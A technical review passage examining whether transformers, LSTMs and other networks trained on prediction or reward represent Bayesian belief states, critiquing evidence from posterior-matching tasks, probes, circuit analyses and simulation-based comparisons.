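In the three-bit example, the network predicts the second bit at position one and the third at position two. The last layer at position one can discard the first bit, as long as an earlier layer keeps it available for an attention head at position two to use in predicting the third bit. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that the last layer can discard information needed later, using two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. C follows both A and B, so an optimal network can give A and B identical vectors at the input to its output layer, and those vectors can't determine the rest of the sequence.

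Their proof covers only that final vector, but an example with a longer delay extends the point to every layer. Suppose a sequence begins with a start marker, and its fourth bit repeats the first, with two fair bits between them. A single attention head can predict this sequence arbitrarily close to optimally. At positions one and two it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is zero, and at position three it attends to position one and copies the bit. Attention weights are never exactly zero in theory, but the unwanted ones can be small enough to round to zero. No layer then holds any trace of the first bit at position two, even though the fourth bit depends on it.

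In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found belief states in small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. They accept that the theory's implication is "much less obvious" for transformers than for recurrent networks, but hypothesise that optimal next-token prediction requires each position to hold, somewhere across its layers, all the information needed to predict the entire future. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that transformers minimising next-token loss "must internally represent" the distribution over the whole future.

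The four-bit network is a counterexample if the claim is about each position. If the claim is about the network as a whole, it is true but nearly trivial, because the network can reread the context. Shai and colleagues argue that a network that discards a distinction now can't use it later. This is true of an LSTM, but a transformer can recover the distinction by rereading the context. Their findings in transformers therefore seem to reflect what training tends to produce, and optimality alone doesn't explain them.

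*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies two ways that training can lead a position to hold information its own prediction doesn't need. In pre-caching, later positions read the information through attention, so their losses train the earlier position to make it available. In circuit sharing, the same weights operate at every position, so a head that learns to fetch a bit where it is useful may also fetch it elsewhere.

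Rofin and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered the state of squares that affected the legal next moves better than that of squares that didn't, but recovered both better than chance. For the squares that didn't matter, the training signal from the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed. This suggests that some information about the more distant future is a by-product of training, and is less certain to be represented than information the network needs immediately. Pre-caching may play a smaller part in language models. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) found clear evidence of it in a synthetic task, but in language models the features that helped with later tokens mostly seemed to be those already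 useful for the current one. Pre-caching increased with model size.

Training can also deliberately add the pressure a transformer otherwise lacks to summarize the past in a single vector. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer together with a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. If both the token predictions and the vector predictions are exact, the current vector must determine the distribution over the whole sequence of future tokens, by essentially the same argument as for recurrent machines.

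### What different losses fix

Log loss fixes the whole predictive distribution, whereas squared error fixes only its mean. If a network answers a when the true value is y, its expected squared error in context c is

E[(y − a)² | c] = Var(y | c) + (E[y | c] − a)²,

which is lowest when a is the posterior mean of y. For a coin this makes no difference, because the probability of heads determines the whole distribution. For real-valued outputs it can make a large one. Suppose every y comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the latent task is its variance. Under squared error, a machine that always answers zero is optimal and needs no state at all. Under log loss, a recurrent machine has to keep the number of observations and the sum of their squares, or something equivalent.

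Even under squared error, a recurrent network can need to track uncertainty, although it outputs only a mean. Suppose y = wx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean of w is 0 before any examples, and also after three examples at x = 1 whose y values sum to zero. A further example with x = 1 and y = 1 should move the mean to 0.5 in the first case but only to 0.2 in the second. The current mean doesn't determine the next one, so a recurrent network must also keep track of how certain it is. A transformer could instead recompute the mean from the examples each time. When a transformer trained on squared error matches ridge regression, the formula for this posterior mean, its outputs therefore don't test whether it represents the posterior's width.

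Achieving optimal rewards can constrain a network's internal state even less than making optimal predictions does. Mikulik and colleagues trained agents on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Several policies can be optimal in these problems, so they compared the agents' rewards with the Bayesian optimum instead of comparing action probabilities.

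### Limits of depth and tractability

Sometimes the posterior is easy to update step by step but hard to compute in a fixed number of layers. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups when each token names a rearrangement of the cups. A recurrent machine can do this with only five states. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in the complexity class TC⁰. Tracking the ball is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no single transformer of this kind can track the ball through sequences of every length.

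*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) reports that, on NC¹-hard tasks, a transformer failed on sequences longer than those in training, while a recurrent latent model trained alongside it made no errors at any length. The result fits the theory, though a transformer can also fail on long sequences for reasons unrelated to depth.

For hidden Markov models that forget quickly, *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a belief state computed from a fixed number of recent tokens approximates the one computed from all of them. In the alarm example, three observations brought the two observers' beliefs close together. A transformer could therefore predict almost optimally by combining a few recent tokens separately at each position, without passing a belief from one position to the next.

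For some tasks, no known efficient algorithm computes the posterior. Suppose the latent task is a hidden assignment of true or false to n variables, with all assignments equally likely. Each example gives a clause such as "A or not B or C", together with whether the assignment makes it true. Anyone with an optimal predictor could feed it the clauses of a logical formula one at a time, each labelled true, and record the probability it gave each label before seeing it. By the chain rule, the product of these probabilities is the fraction of all assignments that satisfy the whole formula. Computing that fraction is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, no efficient predictor is exactly optimal on every context of this kind, though a network could still do well on the contexts it usually receives.

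### One function, many circuits

Even when a transformer can compute the posterior predictive exactly, there is usually more than one way to do it. For the coin, a single attention head is enough. Place a start marker in front of the flips and give it the value 1/2, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Set the attention scores so that the marker gets twice the weight of any flip. After k heads in n flips, the head's output is

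(2 · 1/2 + k) / (n + 2) = (k + 1)/(n + 2),

which is exactly right. An MLP layer can then convert this number into the scores from which the network computes its output probabilities. If the network has no other information about position, its vectors at the last flip are identical, at every layer, after a single head and after head, tail, head, head. The futures differ, so this is another optimal transformer whose current position lacks the information to predict them.

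A different transformer could use attention to compute the proportion of heads and the number of flips. Its MLP layers could then compute the posterior weights of 101 candidate biases and average over them, as the grid machine does. It would make the same predictions to within a rounding error and fit the algorithmic claim much better. The choice of circuit can also affect what a linear probe finds. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that perfectly predicts a process of two random bits followed by their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 otherwise). The hand-built transformer's activations do not represent the belief states linearly, unlike those of the transformer they trained on the same process.

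Looking inside a network may not settle which algorithm it uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, and found 85 subnetworks that each computed it perfectly on their own. Each subnetwork's activations were consistent with an average of 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates.

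They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

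Some of these explanations differ only in which neurons they involve, so there are fewer distinct algorithms than the totals suggest. The networks were also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem persists in large language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a related difficulty in those models. Circuits made of whole components varied little between examples of the same task, but they overlapped heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

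An intervention is therefore most informative when it would change the output of rival algorithms in different ways. In the grid-like transformer, setting the weights on all coin biases above 0.5 to zero and rescaling the rest should lower the predicted probability of heads to 0.5 or below. The same intervention is not possible in the single-head transformer, because it has no such weights.

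## Comparing model outputs with the exact posterior

Training on log loss pushes a network towards the posterior predictive but doesn't guarantee that it gets there, so researchers have to check. They can't do this with ordinary text, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a newspaper article. Agarwal and colleagues instead trained small networks on "Bayesian wind tunnels", artificial tasks whose exact posterior they could calculate at every step. The transformers' predictions came very close to the exact ones. But in one of the main tasks, a much simpler rule that involves no latent task makes the same predictions.

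### Four tasks with a known posterior

For each sequence, Agarwal and colleagues drew a new random bijection, which pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network saw an input, predicted its output, and then saw the correct output before the next input. No input occurred twice. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, such bijections, and training used only 100,000 of them, so the network couldn't have memorised the 2,000 in the test.

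The second task used hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence came from a new model, and a header at the start encoded the model's probabilities, so the network only had to infer the current state. The exact posterior comes from the forward algorithm, which updates the probability α of each state s when a symbol o arrives:

αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) · Σ_s′ T(s | s′) · αₜ₋₁(s′).

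The sum moves the old probabilities forward by one step, using the transition probabilities T. The factor E is the probability that state s emits the new symbol. Training sequences had 20 observations, and the tests also used sequences of 30 and 50. The paper describes the network's target in two ways, as the next symbol and as the current hidden state. The difference matters because a network trained to output hidden-state probabilities must represent them at its output, whatever it does elsewhere.

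The third task was linear regression. Each sequence had three hidden weights drawn from a Gaussian prior, and the network saw six noisy examples before predicting a seventh output. Agarwal and colleagues divided the range of outputs into 41 bins so that the network would predict a distribution and not only a mean. In the fourth task, the network saw 16 pairs of cues and targets and then had to give the targets for three cues. No uncertainty remains once the pairs are in the context, and Agarwal and colleagues included this task to test retrieval, not Bayesian updating.

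### How close the predictions came

The main error measure is the average difference in entropy between the network's prediction and the exact one. Entropy measures uncertainty, and an even choice among n options has an entropy of log₂ n bits. Transformers optimised for a single task had an error of about 0.003 bits on bijections. On hidden Markov models, the error was 0.000075 bits at the training length, 0.0125 bits at length 30 and 0.029 bits at length 50. Multilayer perceptrons of similar size, which have no attention, had errors of around 0.4 bits on both tasks.

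Two completely different predictions can have the same entropy. After ten pairs of a bijection, the correct prediction divides the probability evenly among the ten outputs not yet seen. A predictor that divided it evenly among the ten outputs already seen would have the right entropy, log₂ 10 or 3.32 bits, but would be wrong every time. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also compare the full distributions, reporting an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00082 nats on bijections and 0.00011 nats on hidden Markov models.

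They also report the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It averaged 0.027 and 0.018 on the two tasks. These averages don't quite fit the reported divergences. By Pinsker's inequality, an average distance of 0.018 requires an average divergence of at least 2 × 0.018², or 0.00065 nats, about six times the reported figure. Even the larger divergence would indicate a close match, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

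The match was looser in regression, where the transformer's divergence was 0.034 nats and the multilayer perceptron's was 0.22. A Gaussian prediction with the right width has a divergence of 0.034 nats if its mean is off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the retrieval task, the transformer gave the right target every time.

### Two ways to predict a bijection

Before any pairs appear, all 20! bijections are equally likely. Each pair rules out the bijections that disagree with it and leaves the others equally likely. After three pairs, 17! bijections remain, about 3.6 × 10¹⁴. For the fourth input, each of the 17 unseen outputs is the answer in exactly 16! of them, so its posterior predictive probability is 16!/17!, or 1/17. At position k, the same calculation gives each unseen output a probability of

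1 / (20 − k + 1),

and gives every output already seen a probability of zero.

Crossing out each output as it appears and dividing the probability evenly among the rest gives the same predictions without using bijections. This method needs only 20 yes-or-no marks. It doesn't need to record which input went with which output, because no input repeats and the pairings therefore can't affect a later prediction. For example, the pairs 1 → 7 and 2 → 4 leave entirely different bijections from 1 → 4 and 2 → 7, but they produce the same marks. After ten pairs with known inputs, specifying the ten outputs in order takes about 39 bits, while specifying which ten have appeared takes about 17.

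So if the latent task is the bijection, a model can predict optimally without satisfying even the informational claim. A recurrent network could retain none of the pairings and still predict perfectly. A transformer can reread the pairings in its context, but its predictions don't show whether it uses them.

One attention head is enough to apply the crossing-out rule from the second pair onwards. The head can attend equally to all earlier outputs, giving each a weight of at least 1/18 over the 19 positions in a sequence. The matrices that follow can then multiply these weights by −360 and add the results to the scores of the matching symbols. This puts every output already seen at least 20 points below the other symbols, so its probability is negligible, and the final softmax divides the remaining probability evenly among the others.

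Crossing out can itself be described as Bayesian. It starts with 20 equally likely answers, removes those that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. But the hypotheses in this description are the 20 possible answers to the current question, not the 20! bijections. Although the enormous number of bijections rules out memorisation, it doesn't make the prediction difficult, and it is no evidence that the network represents bijections at all.

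The comparison of full distributions also includes inputs that had already appeared, although the training sequences, as described, never repeat an input. The transformer's predictions for these repeated inputs were almost exact. To handle repeats, the simple rule must also look for an earlier occurrence of the input and copy the output next to it. Which output goes with which input now matters, but the network only has to look it up.

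### What the match in outputs establishes

A small error does exclude some mechanisms. A network that ignored the context and gave every output a probability of 1/20 would have an average entropy error of about 1.1 bits. One that forgot a single output would divide the probability among one option too many, which would produce an error of 0.07 bits at the second position and 0.58 bits at the nineteenth. The transformer's average error is 0.003 bits, so it can only rarely have forgotten an output. The match shows that training found a function very close to the optimum and that the network has access to the set of outputs seen so far. It doesn't show whether the network crosses out symbols or eliminates bijections.

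Agarwal and colleagues say that their claim is about "the input-output function the transformer computes", as opposed to uncertainty over the network's weights. That phrase is also a good description of what evidence from outputs can support. Elsewhere they make a stronger claim, that the tasks test whether networks "genuinely implement Bayesian inference rather than merely mimicking it". For bijections, outputs alone can't test this, because mimicking the inference and implementing it would produce the same function.

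A different prior would make the test more demanding. Suppose half the sequences used a random bijection, and the other half used one of the 20 that shift every symbol by a fixed number of places, wrapping from 20 to 1. After the single pair 3 → 7, a shift and a random bijection are still equally likely, because each gives 7 a probability of 1/20. If the next input is 5, the posterior predictive gives 9 a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/19, or about 0.53. Crossing out gives it only 0.05. If 9 then appears, the probability of a shift rises to 0.95. A network that matched these numbers would need more information than which outputs had appeared, but it could get this by comparing the differences between inputs and outputs, without representing a probability for each bijection.

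### Three architectures with nearly the same predictions

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformer with an LSTM and with Mamba, a more recent recurrent network in which the current input controls how the state changes. The errors below come from this comparison, not from the task-optimised models. The last column gives accuracy on the retrieval task.

| Architecture | Bijections, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Retrieval, accuracy |
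|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |

On bijections, all three came within about 0.01 bits of the exact entropy. The transformer can access every earlier output when it makes a prediction, whereas the LSTM and Mamba can predict this well only if their states carry a nearly complete record of which outputs have appeared. This is clear evidence that different implementations can produce nearly the same predictions. It is weaker evidence that different algorithms can, since all three networks could be ruling out outputs that have already appeared, each in its own way. Agarwal and colleagues say the LSTM succeeds because it only has to keep "the set of observed outputs".

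The near-tie on bijections did not carry over to hidden Markov models, where the LSTM did about as badly as the multilayer perceptron. Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with three "inference primitives": accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying beliefs forward as a hidden state changes, and retrieving stored items by content. In their account, transformers can do all three, Mamba does the first two well but has trouble with retrieval, and LSTMs can only accumulate evidence.

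The table probably doesn't measure what each architecture can do. On hidden Markov models, the task-optimised transformer's error is 0.000075 bits, more than 600 times smaller than the 0.049 bits in the comparison and far below Mamba's 0.024. Training evidently made more difference than the choice between those two architectures. The LSTM's failure is also hard to attribute to recurrence, because the forward algorithm is recurrent too, and it needs only the five current probabilities and the 50 numbers that describe the hidden Markov model.

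In the retrieval task, random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time among all 256 possible targets and 6% of the time among the 16 in the context. The LSTM's 0.5% accuracy suggests that it hadn't learned which targets had appeared, although it had done something very similar with bijections. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their conclusions describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, not absolute limits.

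The comparison also changed one of the paper's conclusions about mechanism. The abstract of an earlier version, from January 2026, contrasted transformers only with multilayer perceptrons and said the results explained "the necessity of attention". But Mamba, which has no attention, had a lower error than the transformer on hidden Markov models. The revised paper instead credits the broader ability to route information according to its content.

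### Evidence from inside the networks

Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the transformers and proposed a three-stage mechanism, in which the first layer sets up a "hypothesis frame", the middle layers eliminate hypotheses, and the last layers refine the confidence of the prediction. If the evidence for these stages favoured eliminating bijections over crossing out symbols, it would help distinguish the two procedures, which can't be done from the outputs alone.

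The evidence for the hypothesis frame is that the first layer's keys for different input symbols are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors. But these are keys for 20 symbols, not for bijections, and a model with 192-dimensional vectors cannot have 20! mutually perpendicular directions. A network that crosses out symbols also has to tell them apart. The difference from chance may also be small. A companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), gives the expected value for random vectors of d dimensions as √(2/(πd)), which is 0.058 when d is 192.

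Removing any single layer of the network raised the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer was especially important. This shows that the trained network depends on these parts, but not what they compute. A network using the simple rule would depend just as much on a head that collects the outputs already seen. The increase in error may also be small in absolute terms, since ten times an error of 0.003 bits is only 0.03 bits.

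Attention became more concentrated in deeper layers, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as the model narrowing down to the feasible hypotheses. In the bijection task, however, the output positions available to a head contain exactly the answers that are no longer possible. Concentrated attention on those positions would fit the crossing-out rule at least as well.

Agarwal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the exact posterior's entropy from the residual stream. They report that the MLP layers improved the probes the most, and conclude that these layers carry out most of the numerical update. They also found that, late in training, attention outputs spread out along a smooth curve ordered by entropy, while the attention patterns hardly changed.

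For bijections, the entropy is log₂(20 − k + 1), which depends only on the position k. The transformer receives a learned vector for each position as part of its input, so a probe could predict the entropy from the position alone. A curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position. Therefore, neither the probe result nor the curve shows that the network has computed anything from the pairs.

Comparing two contexts with the same outputs but swapped pairings would be a better test. The entropy, position and correct prediction are the same for both, and only the posterior over bijections differs. If the network eliminates bijections, some activation that the prediction depends on should differ between the contexts. If it only crosses out symbols, exchanging the relevant activations between them should change nothing.

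### What is different about hidden Markov models

The hidden Markov task is harder to solve with a shortcut, because the entropy depends on the symbols as well as the position. The close match is therefore more impressive, but it doesn't show that the transformer uses the forward algorithm. A nine-layer transformer can't pass a belief along 20 positions one step at a time, so it can't be running that algorithm in its usual sequential form.

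Agarwal and colleagues found that randomly relabelling the hidden states left the error almost unchanged, and took this as a sign that the computation doesn't depend on the labels. But they drew the models from a distribution that treats all labels alike, so a relabelled model is as likely as the original. Any network that does well across the training distribution should pass this test.

Switching off attention in the top two layers multiplied the error by about 21 at the training length, which still left it near 0.002 bits, and by more than 60 at length 50. The late layers evidently matter much more for long sequences, perhaps because they keep a recursive update stable, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, or because they collect evidence from further back.

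In Mamba, the last layer's activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, and the variation within each cluster followed the entropy. This is consistent with a representation of the posterior, though a network choosing among five answers would tend to form a cluster for each answer anyway. A linear probe on that layer explained only 40% of the variance in entropy, even though Mamba predicted accurately. For the LSTM, which predicted badly, the probe explained 0.4%. Entropy isn't a linear function of the probabilities, so a linear probe can do poorly even on a network that represents the whole posterior.

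### The companion papers

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, ask how training produces these internal patterns. For a single attention head, they derive how the loss L changes with the score s that position i gives to position j:

∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ).

Here α is the attention weight, b is the rate at which the loss rises as more of the value at j reaches i, and b̄ᵢ is the average of b over all positions, weighted by attention. Training lowers the scores of positions whose values are worse than average and raises the scores of those whose values are better. It also adjusts each value to suit the positions that attend to it. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compare this to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data to sources and updating the sources. They call the comparison an interpretive framework and don't claim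 that the network runs the method. The equation holds for any attention head trained on log loss, including one that learns to cross out symbols, so it can't show that training favours a Bayesian algorithm.

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* looks for the same patterns in pretrained language models. It reports that the key directions are closer to perpendicular than they were at the start of training, and closer than random vectors would be. Its measurements don't support the comparison with random vectors. In Pythia-410M, an open language model, the average cosine was 0.11 to 0.13. The paper compares such values with 0.11, the expected value for random 64-dimensional vectors, but the vectors it measured in this model have 1,024 dimensions, for which its formula gives about 0.025.

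In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the entropy pattern affects the model's predictions. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with labelled words, such as "happy is positive", and found a direction in its value vectors that correlated with the entropy of its predictions. Removing this direction from five layers at once reduced the correlation from 0.27 to 0.07. The match between the model's predictions and the Bayesian reference changed by less than 1%, and removing a random direction instead slightly improved the match. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the pattern is a "representational trace" of inference and does not carry it out. Pythia was already far from Bayes-optimal on these prompts, with an entropy error of 0.44 bits, so the result may not apply to the small transformers. It does show that a direction can track uncertainty without the model's predictions depending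 on it.

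## Comparing recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal state machines

A recurrent network stores its memory in a fixed-size state, so researchers can compare that state directly with the state of a Bayesian predictor. In 2019 Ortega and colleagues argued that a trained network's memory is a sufficient statistic of its past observations, and that the network therefore works as a state machine that tracks the uncertainties in its task. When Mikulik and colleagues tested this in 2020, they could translate the networks' states into Bayesian states very well, but the reverse translation often failed. Networks with random weights do about as well on part of the test, which weakens the evidence from the successful direction.

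### The claim about sufficient statistics

For coin flips, the smallest machine that predicts optimally is the counter machine, which has one state for each pair of head and tail counts. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten flips and plotted its memory along the two directions in which it varied most. The points formed a lattice that closely resembled the counter machine's.

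That comparison was only visual, and Ortega and colleagues accepted that training doesn't enforce the smallest machine. They wrote that in practice networks often keep more than the minimum, and that training runs with different random starting weights can produce different machines. This agrees with the general proof for recurrent machines.

### What it means for one machine to simulate another

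Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the notion of simulation from computer science to compare machines whose states look nothing alike. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ maps each state of N to a state of M and meets two conditions. If N moves from state s to state s′ on an input, M must move from φ(s) to φ(s′) on the same input. N in state s must also give the same output as M in state φ(s). The machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

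The coin machines show why both directions matter. The counter machine simulates the list machine, because φ can count the heads and tails in a list. But the list machine can't simulate the counter machine. The counter machine is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, and φ can map that state to only one list, while the list machine holds a different list in each case. The machine that stores less therefore simulates the one that stores more. For sequences of up to 20 flips, the counter machine has 231 states and the list machine has more than two million.

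The function g in the general proof is a φ of this kind, so the smallest optimal machine simulates every exactly optimal recurrent network, however the network works inside. Only the reverse result, that the network simulates the machine, can show something that optimal prediction doesn't already imply.

Even if the recurrent network and the Bayes-optimal state machine could simulate each other, that would not settle whether they use the same algorithm. The grid machine and the counter machine simulate each other to within rounding error, because each pair of counts corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities, but only the grid machine averages over biases. Simulation compares the states before and after a step, not the calculation in between. The Bayes-optimal coin predictor that Mikulik and colleagues used is a counter machine.

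### The approximate test

An LSTM's state is a vector of real numbers, so Mikulik and colleagues replaced exact simulation with an approximate version. They trained ten networks on each of 14 tasks, with episodes of 20 steps. In ten of the tasks, the networks predicted coin flips, rolls of a three-sided die, or numbers from an exponential or Gaussian distribution with an unknown parameter. The other four were bandit problems with two options. They trained the prediction networks on log loss, with states of 64 numbers, and the bandit networks on reward, with states of 512.

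Mikulik and colleagues gave a network and the matching Bayesian agent the same inputs and recorded the states of both. They reduced the network's state to its two to four main directions of variation, as many as the Bayesian state has dimensions. They then trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to learn φ from 500 episodes and measured its accuracy on 500 new ones.

The comparison used two measures. State dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the state that φ produces and the other machine's actual state. Output dissimilarity compares the outputs of the original state and the translated state, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for predictions and the difference in reward for bandits.

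The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayesian agents. When φ mapped network states to Bayesian states, the state and output dissimilarities were both low. When it mapped Bayesian states to network states, the state dissimilarity was still mostly low, but the outputs often didn't match.

### Why the reverse translation fails

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep distinctions that the Bayesian agents drop. For example, a network might be in different states after heads-tails-heads and after tails-heads-heads. Because φ minimises squared error, it would then give roughly the average of the two states, which may not work even if both of them do.

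Another possible cause is the way Mikulik and colleagues put a Bayesian state into a network. They used φ to set only the main directions, and set all the others to their average values. In the trained networks, the main directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance. If the predictions depend on some of the remaining 3% to 12%, the translated state will give poor predictions even in a network whose state doesn't depend on the order of the flips. The low state dissimilarity doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the main directions. A more direct test would be to give a network the same flips in different orders and measure how much its final states differ.

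### Random networks and flexible maps

Mikulik and colleagues also tested untrained networks and found that their state dissimilarity often didn't differ significantly from that of the trained ones. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights is likely to follow a different path through its state space for every input history. Its state then identifies the entire history, and a flexible φ can map that state to the Bayesian one.

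A machine that stores a single number can have the same property. The number starts at 0, and after each coin flip the machine halves it, then adds 1 for heads or subtracts 1 for tails. It ends at 0.75 after heads-tails-heads, 1.25 after tails-heads-heads and −0.25 after heads-heads-tails. Each sequence of flips gives a different number, so some function maps all three of these to "two heads, one tail". That function does all the counting, and the machine's update rule was not learned from coin flips.

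Output dissimilarity separates trained networks from random ones, because a random network predicts badly. But in the direction from network to Bayesian agent, it adds little to the comparison of behaviour. If φ recovers the Bayesian state accurately, the Bayesian agent's output from that state is the Bayesian prediction, so output dissimilarity measures how far the network's prediction is from the Bayesian one, which the behavioural comparison has already measured. A network with random recurrent weights and a well-trained output layer could therefore do well on both measures in this direction.

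A sufficiently flexible map between an algorithm and a network can prove little, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, provided the network keeps different inputs distinct at every layer and meets a few other conditions. They test a match by intervention, exchanging activations between two inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

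In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used the task of completing text that ends with a phrase such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. They found maps that matched an algorithm for this task to randomly initialised language models with 100% accuracy, although those models couldn't do the task. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, but here the learned maps also worked on new examples.

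A low state dissimilarity with a flexible φ shows that the network's state contains the information, but not that training put it in a useful form. How simple the map can be while remaining accurate is more informative. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, simpler maps became accurate as training progressed, and linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in fully trained language models. Repeating the comparison of Mikulik and colleagues with a linear φ, on both trained and untrained networks, would better test what training contributes, although a linear φ could miss a state that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

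### Whether the machines are structurally equivalent

Of the three claims, the informational one has the most support. The Bayesian state can be recovered from the trained networks, as theory suggests it should be for good recurrent predictors, though the untrained networks show how easy this is to achieve. The representational claim has only partial support. The predictions must depend on something equivalent to the counts, but putting Bayesian states into the networks gave mixed results. The method doesn't test the algorithmic claim.

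Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the networks and the Bayesian agents are approximately structurally equivalent. This seems too strong, because their definition of equivalence requires each to simulate the other, and they report that simulation in one direction often failed. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the Bayesian agent is a good simplified description of the network.

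Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks whether machines that behave almost identically must also have similar structures. This is broadly true of machines whose next state depends only on the current state, the input and the output, although the theorem compares minimal machines and assumes that their belief states are sufficiently distinguishable. It is not true in general of machines that can also move at random between hidden states, because some simple behaviours have implementations that no approximate homomorphism can connect. An LSTM's updates are not random, but the positive result still wouldn't apply to an LSTM that stores more than a minimal machine does.

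### Agents trained on reward alone

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to six classes of task. One was a bandit problem like those of Mikulik and colleagues, and another had payoffs that changed over time. Two were versions of the Tiger problem, where an agent must choose between two doors. It loses 100 points if it opens the door hiding a tiger and gains 10 if it opens the one hiding a treasure. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is right only 80% or 70% of the time. In the harder version, the tiger sometimes changes doors.

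The Bayesian state in the Tiger problem is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. On average, opening a door gains points only if the chance of choosing the treasure is above 10/11 (about 91%). If the tiger stays put and the reports are 80% accurate, two matching reports are enough because they raise that chance to 94%. At 70% accuracy, two matching reports raise it to only 84%, and a third raises it to 93%.

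Kuo and colleagues compared two designs, each with a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow "bottleneck" layer of 4 to 16 units. In the first, they trained the whole network using reward. In the second, they trained the recurrent layer and the bottleneck to predict the next observation and reward, with a penalty on how much the bottleneck's probability distribution changed at each step. Here they used reward to train only the policy, the part that reads the bottleneck and chooses actions.

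Both designs earned near-optimal reward on most tasks. The table gives the state dissimilarity, in hundredths, when φ mapped Bayesian states to network states.

| Task | Bottleneck, reward only | Bottleneck, with prediction | Recurrent layer, reward only | Recurrent layer, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Changing bandit, both options alike | 2.4 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
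| Fixed tiger, 80% accuracy | 8.0 | 2.9 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accuracy | 7.1 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 20.7 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | 53.7 | 39.3 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 32.8 |

On the two-armed bandit, the network trained only on reward acted almost optimally, but its bottleneck was much further from the Bayesian state than the predictive network's was. Near-optimal action evidently doesn't require a compact belief state. However, the error is measured in units of the network's own activations, and Kuo and colleagues describe no rescaling, so a layer with smaller activations would automatically get a lower error.

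The opposite direction avoids this problem because both designs then have the same Bayesian target. Prediction also reduced the bottleneck's error in that direction on the two-armed bandit, from 5.4 to 1.8. But on several of the changing-bandit and Tiger tasks, the reward-only bottleneck had an equal or lower error. The reward-only networks on those tasks had kept the belief, along with other information.

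Training with prediction didn't consistently make the recurrent layer more compact, and on the two-armed bandit that layer's error was almost twice as high as with reward alone. The recurrent layer carries the memory from one step to the next, and the bottleneck only summarises it, so the predictive networks computed a compact belief from a memory that contained more. Because their policy could read only the bottleneck, these networks are better evidence for the representational claim than the LSTMs of Mikulik and colleagues. But their design encouraged a compact summary, so they don't show that ordinary training would produce one.

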